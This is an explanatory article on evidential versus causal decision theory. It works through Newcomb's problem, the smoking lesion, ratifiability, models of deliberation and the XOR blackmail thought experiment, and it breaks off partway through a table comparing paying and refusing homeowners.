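# Evidential and causal decision theory, XOR blackmail, and penalties based on correlation

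## Two ways to score an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its two main schools agree that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses the probability of each result given that it performs the act. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers what the act would probably cause, and leaves unchanged the probability of anything the act cannot influence.

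The two rules usually rank the same act highest. They can differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. If that thing is bad, an evidential agent lowers the act's score and may give up money or pleasure to avoid the act. In XOR blackmail, a case that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, such an agent pays a blackmailer although the payment prevents nothing. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over whether lowering an act's score for this reason is a mistake.

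### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be in the respects that matter to the choice, and an act and a state together determine one outcome. A utility function, u, gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between these numbers matter; the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. A probability function, Pr, gives the agent's confidence that a given claim is true.

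*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, passing without studying at 5, and failing without studying at −2. She notices that not studying is better if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8), so she doesn't study.

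Her mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. The usual tool for repairing it is conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written Pr(B | A), is Pr(A and B) divided by Pr(A). If the student thinks there is a 50% chance that she will study and a 45% chance that she will both study and pass, then her probability of passing given that she studies is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Let her probability of passing given that she does not study be 0.2. Studying then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study. (The division has no answer when Pr(A) is zero, so an act that the agent is certain not to perform has no score of this kind.)

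However, conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the second toss because the coin may favour heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. The distinction makes no difference in the student's case, because studying is evidence of passing exactly to the extent that it helps her pass. The two theories differ on what to do when the distinction matters.

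### The two formulas

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put both theories into one notation. They divide each state into the factors that lie causally downstream of the act, C, and the factors that lie upstream, K. "Upstream" here means simply "not downstream". K therefore takes in the causes of the act, but also a prediction that someone made yesterday, or anything else the act does not influence. With V for the evidential score of an act A and U for its causal score, the formulas are:

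```
EDT:  V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

CDT:  U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K)     · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)
```

The sign Σ_K means "add up over every possible K". Reading from the right, one takes the utility of a complete outcome, averages over the possible effects of the act in a given upstream situation, and then averages over the upstream situations. The inner average is the same in both lines. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow calls its probabilities, Pr(C | K, A), the causal part of the calculation and Pr(K | A) the evidential part. CDT differs from EDT only in using Pr(K) instead of Pr(K | A).

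Both approaches have some appeal. An agent that wants to know how much utility it would get from A has reason to look only at worlds in which it does A, and the probability of K in those worlds is Pr(K | A). But A cannot affect K, so it seems odd to let the probability of K depend on which act the agent is considering. Isaacs and Levinstein, who go on to argue against EDT, concede that at this level of abstraction neither argument refutes the other.

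### Conditioning and intervening

The same contrast has a version in terms of causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use the smallest graph that will do. A hidden state s influences the agent's act a, and s and a together influence what the agent ends up observing, e. The joint probability then splits into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

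```
P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)
```

An evidential agent conditions on the act. That keeps the middle factor, P(a | s), and uses it in reverse: hidden states that made the act likely gain probability, and the others lose it. A causal agent intervenes on the act instead. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(a) for this, and the recipe is to set a by fiat, strike out the factor P(a | s), and leave everything else as it was. On the graph this amounts to rubbing out the arrows that lead into the act. The two calculations give:

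```
conditioning:  P(e | a)     = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

intervening:   P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s)     · P(e | s, a)
```

These are the probabilities in the EDT and CDT formulas, with s in place of K and e in place of C. A barometer illustrates the difference between them. A low reading is evidence of rain, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which mainly presents a third theory of that name, gives an example closer to a choice. An agent may keep either a $1 note or a $100 note. Learning that she took the $1 would suggest that something made it worthwhile, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for every $1 note. But if she took the $1 and the rest of the world stayed as it is, she would end up with $99 less than if she took the $100. Conditioning on her taking the $1 makes such a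 stranger more likely, whereas intervening on her choice takes him into account only if she already had reason to think he was there.

### The correlation-based penalty

Since the two formulas share their inner sum, it is convenient to give that sum a name. Let v(K, A) be the expected utility of A given that the upstream factors are K. Subtracting the causal score from the evidential one leaves:

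```
V(A) − U(A) = Σ_K [ Pr(K | A) − Pr(K) ] · v(K, A)
```

The bracket is how much the act, taken as evidence, shifts the probability of K. The sum multiplies each shift by the value of doing A in that upstream situation and adds the results. If the act is evidence of good upstream factors, the total is positive and the evidential agent gives the act a bonus. The total is negative if the act points to bad factors, and its size is then the *correlation-based penalty*. That name is specific to this reference, and the philosophical literature has no standard term for the quantity. Harm that the act itself causes lowers V and U equally, through v(K, A), so it is not part of the penalty.

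Two features of the formula matter later. First, the brackets for any one act sum to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one, so an agent cannot change the penalty by adding a constant to every utility. Second, Pr(K) is an average of Pr(K | A) across the available acts, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to perform each. So if a bad K is more probable given one act than it was before, it must be less probable given some other act.

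The idea of separating the two strands is as old as CDT. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal approach in a letter of May 1972, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He pointed out that a probabilistic link between an act and a state can have a causal component and a non-causal one. The two may reinforce or oppose each other, and they may even cancel, so that an act that influences a state is no evidence about it. The subtraction above separates these components. The part that runs through C stays in U, and the part that runs through K becomes the bonus or the penalty.

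### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers had to confront the difference between the two scores because of a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take only the opaque box and for people who take both.

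| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar be one unit of utility. The content of the opaque box is an upstream factor, since the predictor fixed it before the agent acts. The evidential agent's probability that the box is full still depends on the act. It is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

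```
V(one box)   = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0      = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000  = $11,000
```

The evidential agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure at one point, which is a slip; later in the paper the same product comes out correctly.)

The causal agent uses the same probability, p, that the box is full, whichever act it is scoring. One-boxing scores p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing scores p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both boxes.

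To calculate the penalty, we need a value for p, which depends on what the agent expects itself to do. If it thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely, p is one half, and the scores are as follows.

| | Causal score U | Bonus or penalty | Evidential score V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $500,000 | +$490,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $501,000 | −$490,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is penalized $490,000 because it is evidence of an empty box. The split between penalty and bonus depends on what the agent expects to do. For an agent 90% sure that it will take one box, the penalty for two-boxing is $882,000 and the bonus for one-boxing is only $98,000. For an agent 90% sure that it will take both, the penalty is $98,000 and the bonus is $882,000. The two always total $980,000, far more than the $1,000 that two-boxing causes the agent to gain. Gallow observes that CDT's scores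 also change with the agent's confidence in its own choice, but their order in Newcomb's problem stays the same.

The predictor can be much less accurate than this, because a weak correlation is enough if the sum that depends on it is large. One-boxing has the higher evidential score once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, a threshold that many readers of *Scientific American* worked out when the magazine ran the puzzle in the 1970s. In Gallow's version, the predictor is right 51% of the time and the sure prize is $10,000. EDT still favours leaving the sure prize behind, by $510,000 to $500,000.

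The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on any of these numbers. The $1,000,000 is already in the opaque box or it is not. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. An act that does better than its rival in every state *dominates* it, and it seems plain that an agent should never choose a dominated act. The textbook chapter on the two theories adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the agent knows this without hearing the advice.

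But the student with the exam also reasoned by dominance, and she was wrong. Everyone agrees that such reasoning works only if the states are independent of the acts, but they disagree about whether that independence must be causal or probabilistic. The student's argument fails either way, because passing the exam depends on studying both causally and probabilistically. The content of the opaque box depends on the choice only probabilistically. An evidential theorist therefore says that the two-boxer repeats the student's mistake. A causal theorist replies that the student's mistake was to ignore the effect of studying on passing, and that the choice has no effect on what is in the box.

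One can also describe Newcomb's problem with a different pair of states, "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". The probabilities of these states do not depend on the act, and neither act dominates, because taking both boxes is better if the predictor is wrong and taking one box is better if it is right. Nozick discussed this description in 1974, in a reply to readers that ran in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, part of Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. In his original essay, he had formulated and then rejected the rule that dominance applies only where states are probabilistically independent of acts. He thought the relevant question was whether the act affects which state obtains, not just our estimate of it.

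Most of his readers disagreed with him. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, with 31.4% favouring two boxes and 21.3% one. One-boxers mainly argue that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers accept this but deny that it bears on the choice, because the predictor has already set out different sums for the two groups before anyone chooses.

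### Where the theories come from

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the classic form of EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He measured the desirability of an act by the agent's expected utility conditional on performing it, without using causal notions. He assessed an act as a piece of news, the same way one might assess a sunny day tomorrow. Gallow quotes his reason for equating the desirability of one's own act with the desirability of the news that one performs it: "you make the news".

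Newcomb's problem persuaded many that an act can be good news without helping to bring about what the agent wants. In a letter, Stalnaker responded by proposing to replace the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". He wrote that only an ostrich would count the merely evidential link as a reason for acting. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the proposal and published it in 1978. They used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what it wants.

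Using probabilities of conditionals creates a problem. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities that the formula needs do not add up to one. Brian Skyrms avoided this in 1980 by dropping the conditionals and separating the factors that the act may influence from those it may not. The CDT formula above is his. David Lewis reached nearly the same formula the following year by a different route. His K's are "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what it does now. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, a reprint of the 1981 paper) treats the rival versions of CDT as one shared idea with differences of emphasis. It also introduced the lasting criticism that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", which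 means choosing an act because it would be good news about matters the act does nothing to change.

In 1999 James Joyce proved a representation theorem general enough to cover both theories. Such a theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Which theory results depends on how one interprets "the probability of a state if one performs the act". Jeffrey himself came to prefer Skyrms's formula among the causal ones. In *Decision*, however, he doubts that Newcomb problems are genuine decision problems, because their descriptions fix too many of the agent's probabilities in advance, including the probability of the act it is supposed to be choosing.

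### When the two scores agree

Yudkowsky and Soares state that EDT and CDT give the same answer when the act causes every correlation between itself and the rest of the world. Pr(K | A) then equals Pr(K) for every upstream factor, so each bracket in the subtraction is zero and V(A) equals U(A). The student's exam meets this condition as long as her decision to study isn't evidence of anything else that affects her result, such as how hard the exam is.

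The condition guarantees that the two theories agree, but they can also agree without it. If the agent fares equally well under every K, the shifts in probability don't affect the score. Even a nonzero penalty may be too small to change the choice, as with a Newcomb predictor that is right 50.01% of the time.

The theories can disagree only if some state that the act does not affect has a different probability given the act. Everitt and colleagues think such situations are fairly common. Spouses predict each other's faithfulness, employers predict the honesty of the people they hire, and parents predict what their children are doing, all imperfectly but much better than chance. Someone who could read an artificial agent's source code might predict its behavior even better. The correlation can also arise without a predictor. If a medical condition causes both a craving and a disease, giving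 in to the craving is evidence of the disease.

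## Correlation from a common cause

The smoking lesion is the standard example of a correlation from a common cause. In this story, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them want to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than abstainers. An agent who knows this and would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion, that having it costs 1,000,000 units of utility, and that smoking is worth 1,000. If the agent takes these percentages as its own conditional probabilities, the evidential scores are:

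```
V(smoke)   = 1,000 − 0.30 × 1,000,000 = −299,000

V(abstain) =     0 − 0.10 × 1,000,000 = −100,000
```

An agent following EDT abstains, while one following CDT smokes because smoking scores 1,000 more than abstaining for any probability p that the agent has the lesion.

For an agent that thinks it equally likely to smoke or abstain, p is 0.2, and the scores divide as follows.

| | Causal score U | Bonus or penalty | Evidential score V |
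|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −199,000 | −100,000 | −299,000 |
| Abstain | −200,000 | +100,000 | −100,000 |

As in Newcomb's problem, the split depends on what the agent expects to do, but here the total is always 200,000. Smoking is worth 1,000, which is 0.1% of 1,000,000, so the evidential agent would smoke only if the two lesion rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Abstaining gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the advice to abstain irrational and attributes it to a naive version of EDT. Some defenders of EDT agree that the agent should smoke, and argue that EDT, properly applied, recommends it.

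### The tickle defence

Their argument begins with the step where the agent applied the percentages to itself. Those percentages describe a mixed population, but the agent also knows whether it wants to smoke, which the percentages don't take into account. Imagine 1,200 people, half of whom feel a craving to smoke.

| | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 500, of whom 175 have the lesion (35%) | 100, of whom 35 have it (35%) |
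| No craving | 100, of whom 5 have it (5%) | 500, of whom 25 have it (5%) |
| Everyone | 600, of whom 180 have it (30%) | 600, of whom 60 have it (10%) |

The bottom row reproduces the original percentages. In each row above it, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. An agent that feels the craving therefore already has evidence that it may have the lesion, and smoking provides no further evidence. Smoking now scores 1,000 − 350,000 = −349,000 and abstaining scores −350,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

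Philosophers call the craving a *tickle*, a sensation that tells the agent about the hidden cause. It *screens off* the lesion from the act: once the agent takes the craving into account, the act makes no difference to the probability of the lesion. Of course, a hidden cause need not produce any sensation. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a rational agent always has a substitute, which is knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. This became known as the *metatickle*. His argument has three steps:

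1. The common cause affects the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, because these determine what a rational agent does.
2. The agent knows what its beliefs and desires are.
3. Given those beliefs and desires, the act is no further evidence of the common cause, or of anything else that the cause produces.

Khan (2023) puts the reasoning into symbols in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A the act.

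```
P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)    C makes no further difference to A

P(C | A & T) = P(C | not-A & T)    so A is no further evidence of C
```

The second line follows from the first because probabilistic independence is symmetric. If the agent knows T, then T has probability 1 and drops out of the calculation. The lesion is then equally probable given either act, so the penalty is zero and EDT agrees with CDT.

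### Slips and hidden motives

The lesion might bypass the agent's beliefs and desires, for example by changing the agent's decision rule. Eells thought a rational agent could ignore this possibility, because it would expect its training and the other sources of its rationality to overwhelm any such influence.

Slips between deciding and acting are harder to dismiss. Bas van Fraassen raised them in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but expects the other to choose as he does. Each also believes that he might fail to carry out his decision, and that whatever makes him fail will probably make the other fail too. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that self-knowledge cannot remove this correlation, since the slip does not come from the prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation.

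Slips cause the same problem in the smoking case. Suppose the agent feels the craving and is equally likely to decide to smoke or to abstain. If it decides to smoke, it always does. If it decides to abstain, it smokes anyway 10% of the time if it has the lesion and 1% of the time if it does not. The probability of the lesion is then about 37% given smoking and 33% given abstaining. This difference lowers the evidential score of smoking by about 41,000 relative to abstaining, far more than the pleasure is worth, so EDT again recommends abstaining.

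Eells and Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that the agent should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. To the extent that it cannot, they argued, standards of rational decision do not apply to its situation. Armendt agrees that there is little point in deliberating if only one act can result. But slips can favour one outcome without making an act inevitable. In the example, the agent carries out a decision to abstain at least 90% of the time, so it has something to decide. If the standards do apply by degrees, EDT still gives bad advice in cases where they apply to a considerable degree.

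Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, doubts that van Fraassen's story is plausible. A stroke or a dose of truth serum might stop a prisoner from carrying out his decision, but why would it happen to him only when it happened to the other prisoner? The smoking lesion doesn't have this problem, because a condition that produces a craving could easily weaken resolve as well.

Agents may also lack the self-knowledge that the defence requires. David Lewis granted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he wanted decision theory to apply to partly rational agents too, including those who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger (2023) replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that CDT also makes heavy demands, since an agent must identify and weigh all the relevant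 causal relationships. He thinks it fair to compare each theory at its best. He adds that access to one's own desires need not be conscious, because beliefs about one's beliefs can be unconscious too.

That is a reasonable way to compare the theories as ideals, but an agent that follows EDT still abstains if it has only the population statistics and can't observe its own motives. Whether self-knowledge would protect an EDT agent from the blackmailer is a separate dispute.

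### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey proposed a different repair, which does not require the agent to discover its motives. The agent should choose only *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no other act looks better. The test separates a decision from the act that follows, so the agent can suppose it has decided to smoke and then ask how abstaining after all would compare.

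Suppose the agent has decided to smoke. The probability of the lesion is then 30%, whether or not the agent carries out the decision. Smoking scores −299,000 and abstaining scores −300,000, so smoking is ratifiable. If the agent has instead decided to abstain, the probability is 10%. Smoking then scores −99,000 and abstaining scores −100,000, so abstaining is not ratifiable.

*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines an act A as ratifiable when U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. U(B | A) is the causal score of B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it was doing A. Evidence from the act can therefore change the probabilities, but the same probabilities are used to score every option.

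Sobel recounts that Jeffrey gave up the proposal because of van Fraassen's example of two prisoners. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess. If he learned that he would stay silent after all, that would suggest that the other prisoner had also failed to carry out a decision to confess, and both would get a light sentence. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure it was the right choice.

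Sometimes no act is ratifiable. In a case that Skyrms calls the Mean Demon, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. The agent loses 50 if the demon correctly predicts the first act, 100 if it correctly predicts the second, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. Whichever act the agent supposes it has decided on, the other looks better. If the agent could randomize in a way the demon couldn't foresee, choosing the first act with probability 2/3 would make the two acts equally good, but Skyrms stipulates that it cannot. With a Nice Demon, who pays the agent 1 or 2 for a correct prediction, both acts are ratifiable, so the test doesn't settle which to choose.

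It is also doubtful that a ratifiable act is always the best one. Armendt discusses a problem from Eells and William Harper in which an accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose option C.

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If the agent has decided on A, the forecast was probably "not C", and B is better. If it has decided on C, the forecast was probably "C", and A is better. Eells and Harper concluded that B is the right choice. CDT recommends B if the agent's initial probability that the forecast was "C" is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is higher. Armendt sees nothing wrong with choosing A when the probability is above 1/2. He thinks being content with a choice afterwards is pleasant but does not make the choice correct. An agent that learns something from its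 own deliberation can apply CDT again with the new probabilities.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey both expected the correlation to disappear by the end of deliberation, but they did not explain how this would happen. In 1982 Skyrms modeled the process for Newcomb's problem, and his results counted against their view. The agent in his model starts with some probability of taking both boxes, which rises whenever two-boxing has the higher evidential score and falls whenever one-boxing does. The agent also assigns one probability to the million being there given one-boxing and another given two-boxing, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

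An agent that starts out undecided has a wide gap, so one-boxing scores higher and the agent becomes more confident that it will one-box. As its confidence grows, the gap narrows. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts tie, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 in the transparent box. Deliberation stops there, with the agent almost certain that it will take one box. This stopping point is stable. If the agent becomes slightly less sure of one-boxing, the gap widens and one-boxing scores higher, and if it becomes slightly surer, the gap narrows and two-boxing scores higher. Either way, the agent returns to the same level of confidence. Only an agent that was nearly certain of two-boxing at the start ends up certain of it.

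Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that an agent's impatience is not part of its preferences about outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. His own model keeps Skyrms's rule that the agent moves towards the act with the higher score. He changes the assumption about the gap, which now closes as the agent continues to reflect, however certain the agent is about what it will do.

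In this model the agent may again lean towards one box at first. But when the two scores tie, the act is still evidence about the box, so the agent has more to learn about itself and keeps deliberating. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing scores higher and the agent starts to lean towards it. Huttegger shows that the agent becomes certain of taking both boxes from almost any starting point. This result doesn't depend on exactly how fast the gap closes.

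The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the gap keeps closing, because EDT favours two-boxing once the gap is small enough. Huttegger doesn't think deliberation always gets that far. An agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent could ever learn by reflection. Such an agent, he says, does not see itself as acting with *integrity*, which means choosing purely on the basis of its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. He regards integrity as the natural setting for decision theory and limits the reconciliation to agents that have it or come close, which excludes the agent with correlated slips.

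### Cases without a dominant act

The reconciliation is easier in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion because each has a dominant act. Once the act stops being evidence, the dominant act is best whatever probability the agent gives to the million or the lesion. In problems without a dominant act, the best choice can depend heavily on such probabilities.

Sobel made this point against Eells with a popcorn case. A filmgoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes the word POPCORN on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is some left. She is suggestible, and nearly sure she will go to the lobby only if the signal makes her. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. CDT recommends staying in her seat, because there is probably no popcorn and going won't produce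 any.

Deliberation makes things worse because going has the higher evidential score, so she becomes more confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. If the correlation eventually disappears, she is left nearly certain of finding popcorn whether or not she goes, and she goes. Ratifiability doesn't help either. If she had decided to stay, learning that she was going anyway would suggest that the signal had worked on her, so staying is not ratifiable, while going is.

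Khan finds a similar limit in Huttegger's model by applying it to Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in and each city looks worse as soon as she leans towards it. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs 1. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and b the probability that he is there given that she flees. Then:

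```
V(stay) = 10a        V(flee) = 9 − 10b        tie when a + b = 0.9
```

In Newcomb's problem the tie depends on the *difference* between two conditional probabilities, and any process that brings them together must take the difference below 0.001. Here the tie depends on their *sum*, which stays the same if a and b move towards each other in equal steps. Khan considers this a plausible way for the gap to close. Where the agent ends up then depends on the starting values of a and b. If a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, the sum is 1 and she becomes certain to stay. A causal agent that deliberates as James Joyce describes would instead settle on a 0.474 probability of fleeing.

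Evidential deliberation can reach 0.474 another way, but only if the two processes in the model run at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan calls such a reconciliation forced. She accepts Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem and proves that it extends to any two-act problem with the same payoff structure, including the smoking lesion.

### Conditioning on confounders

Vassend sees the tickle defence and ratifiability as versions of one method, which is to hold confounders fixed. A *confounder* is a variable that makes two others correlate even though neither causes the other. An evidential agent that uses this method can often reach the same answer as a causal agent. In the smoking case, it could condition on the lesion or on the craving, which lies on the causal path from the lesion to smoking.

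This works if the agent knows whether it has the craving. If it doesn't know, it must average over the two possibilities, and the result depends on the weights. Half of the 1,200 people feel the craving, so equal weights give a lesion probability of 20% for both acts, and the agent smokes. But five in six smokers feel the craving, so EDT's formula gives the craving a weight of 5/6 when the agent scores smoking, and the lesion probability for smoking returns to 30%. Using equal weights for both acts means using CDT's formula, with the craving as the upstream factor K.

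Vassend argues that conditioning on confounders cannot handle some everyday cases at all. In one, someone who knows nothing about computers owns one that sometimes freezes, and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems best to leave the computer alone, because that won't change how likely it is to work, and tinkering will make it less likely. Neither reason requires exact probabilities.

In EDT, the natural way to express these reasons is to say that Pr(works | leave alone) equals Pr(works), and that Pr(works | tinker) is lower than Pr(works). Both cannot be true if there is any chance of tinkering, because Pr(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities. Suppose the computer fails about once every three weeks, so that the owner gives it a 2/3 chance of getting through the next week if he leaves it alone. Let the chance be 1/3 if he tinkers, and let him be 10% likely to tinker.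 Pr(works) is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%. Leaving the computer alone appears to *raise* its chance of working. There is no confounder to condition on, since nothing in the story causes both the tinkering and the failures. (Vassend's proof passes over one exception: if the owner is certain not to tinker, the average gives tinkering no weight and both statements can be true.)

CDT can accept both reasons because it treats an intervention as a change to the causal graph, and leaving a system alone as no change. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild, and a thermostat sets the heating correctly 90% of the time. If someone leaves the thermostat alone, the probability of a comfortable room is 90%. Fixing the heating permanently on or off cuts the arrow from the weather to the heating, and the probability falls to 50%. In Newcomb-type problems, every available act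 cuts the same arrows, and Vassend suggests this is why philosophers had overlooked cases like the thermostat.

EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, since 2/3 is more than 1/3. Vassend acknowledges this but objects that the owner can no longer set Pr(works) to match the computer's record, because that probability now depends partly on how likely he thinks he is to tinker. An evidential theorist can reply fairly easily that the record comes from weeks when nobody was tinkering with the computer, so it is evidence for Pr(works | leave alone), which does match the record.

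Vassend also raises a broader challenge about where an evidential agent may get its conditional probabilities. If any source is allowed, the agent can set Pr(cancer | smoking) equal to the causal probability of cancer after an intervention to smoke. It would then agree with CDT without needing a tickle, but the two theories would no longer differ in any interesting way. He concludes that defenders of EDT must say which conditional probabilities evidence alone can justify.

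## XOR blackmail and how the payment arises

In XOR blackmail, the agent does not have to borrow its conditional probabilities from statistics about other people, because they follow from the rules of the story. The usual version is the one that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put to their readers. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty has found out whether it is true, and has also predicted what she would do on receiving a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor demands $1,000 and explains that she is reading it because exactly one of two statements is true:

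1. The rumour is false, and she will pay the $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. The rumour is true, and she will not pay.

The predictor sends the letter only if this is so. She receives it. Should she pay?

XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two claims is true. The operation is easier to see in the shorter letter in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *termite dilemma*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, where the two claims are "you will pay me $1,000" and "your building has termites". Both letters are sent in the same two of the four possible worlds, the one where you pay and have no termites and the one where you have termites and don't pay.

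| Termites? | Would she pay? | Is exactly one true? | Does the letter arrive? | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No, both are | No | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | $1,000 |
| No | No | No, neither is | No | $0 |

Yudkowsky objects to the name, since this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there and will do nothing to her if she refuses.

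### After the letter arrives

The letter rules out the first and last rows. If she pays, she is in the third row and has no termites. If she refuses, she is in the second and has them. Given that the letter has arrived, the evidential scores are therefore:

```
V(pay)    = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000
```

An agent following EDT pays. Her choice can't affect whether there are termites, so CDT uses the same probability of termites, p, whether or not she pays, as it did for the full box in Newcomb's problem.

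```
U(pay)    = −$1,000 − p × $1,000,000

U(refuse) =         − p × $1,000,000
```

Refusing scores $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal agent refuses.

To find the penalty, we again need a value for p. If the predictor never errs and the letter has arrived, she has termites exactly when she refuses, so p is her probability of refusing. If she is undecided at that point, p is one half.

| | Causal score U | Bonus or penalty | Evidential score V |
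|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$501,000 | +$500,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | −$500,000 | −$500,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The bonus and the penalty always total $1,000,000, the full cost of the termites. The evidential scores don't depend on the rumour's initial probability, so even if only one house in a million had termites, an evidential agent holding the letter would pay any sum below $1,000,000.

Suppose a causal agent refuses to pay and does have termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, if asked what would have happened had she paid, she will answer that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. This answer is also odd, because it imagines that the predictor made a mistake, although the story stipulates that it never does. They think imagining such impossible errors leads CDT astray in other problems, but they agree with its verdict here.

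### What each disposition costs

The correlation in XOR blackmail arises through a common effect, not a common cause as in the smoking lesion. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes a causal graph in which the infestation and the agent's predisposition to pay or refuse both influence whether the predictor sends the letter. Neither influences the other, and they may be unrelated in the general population. But learning that a common effect has occurred can make its causes correlate. For example, holding a ticket and working at the theatre may be unrelated across a town, but if a theatre admits only staff and ticket-holders, anyone inside without a ticket must work there.

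Suppose that 1,000 homeowners would pay if they received the letter, that another 1,000 would refuse, and that 1% of the houses in each group have termites.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | 990 get the letter and pay $1,000 each | 990 get no letter and lose nothing |
| Termites | 10 get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each | 10 get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each |
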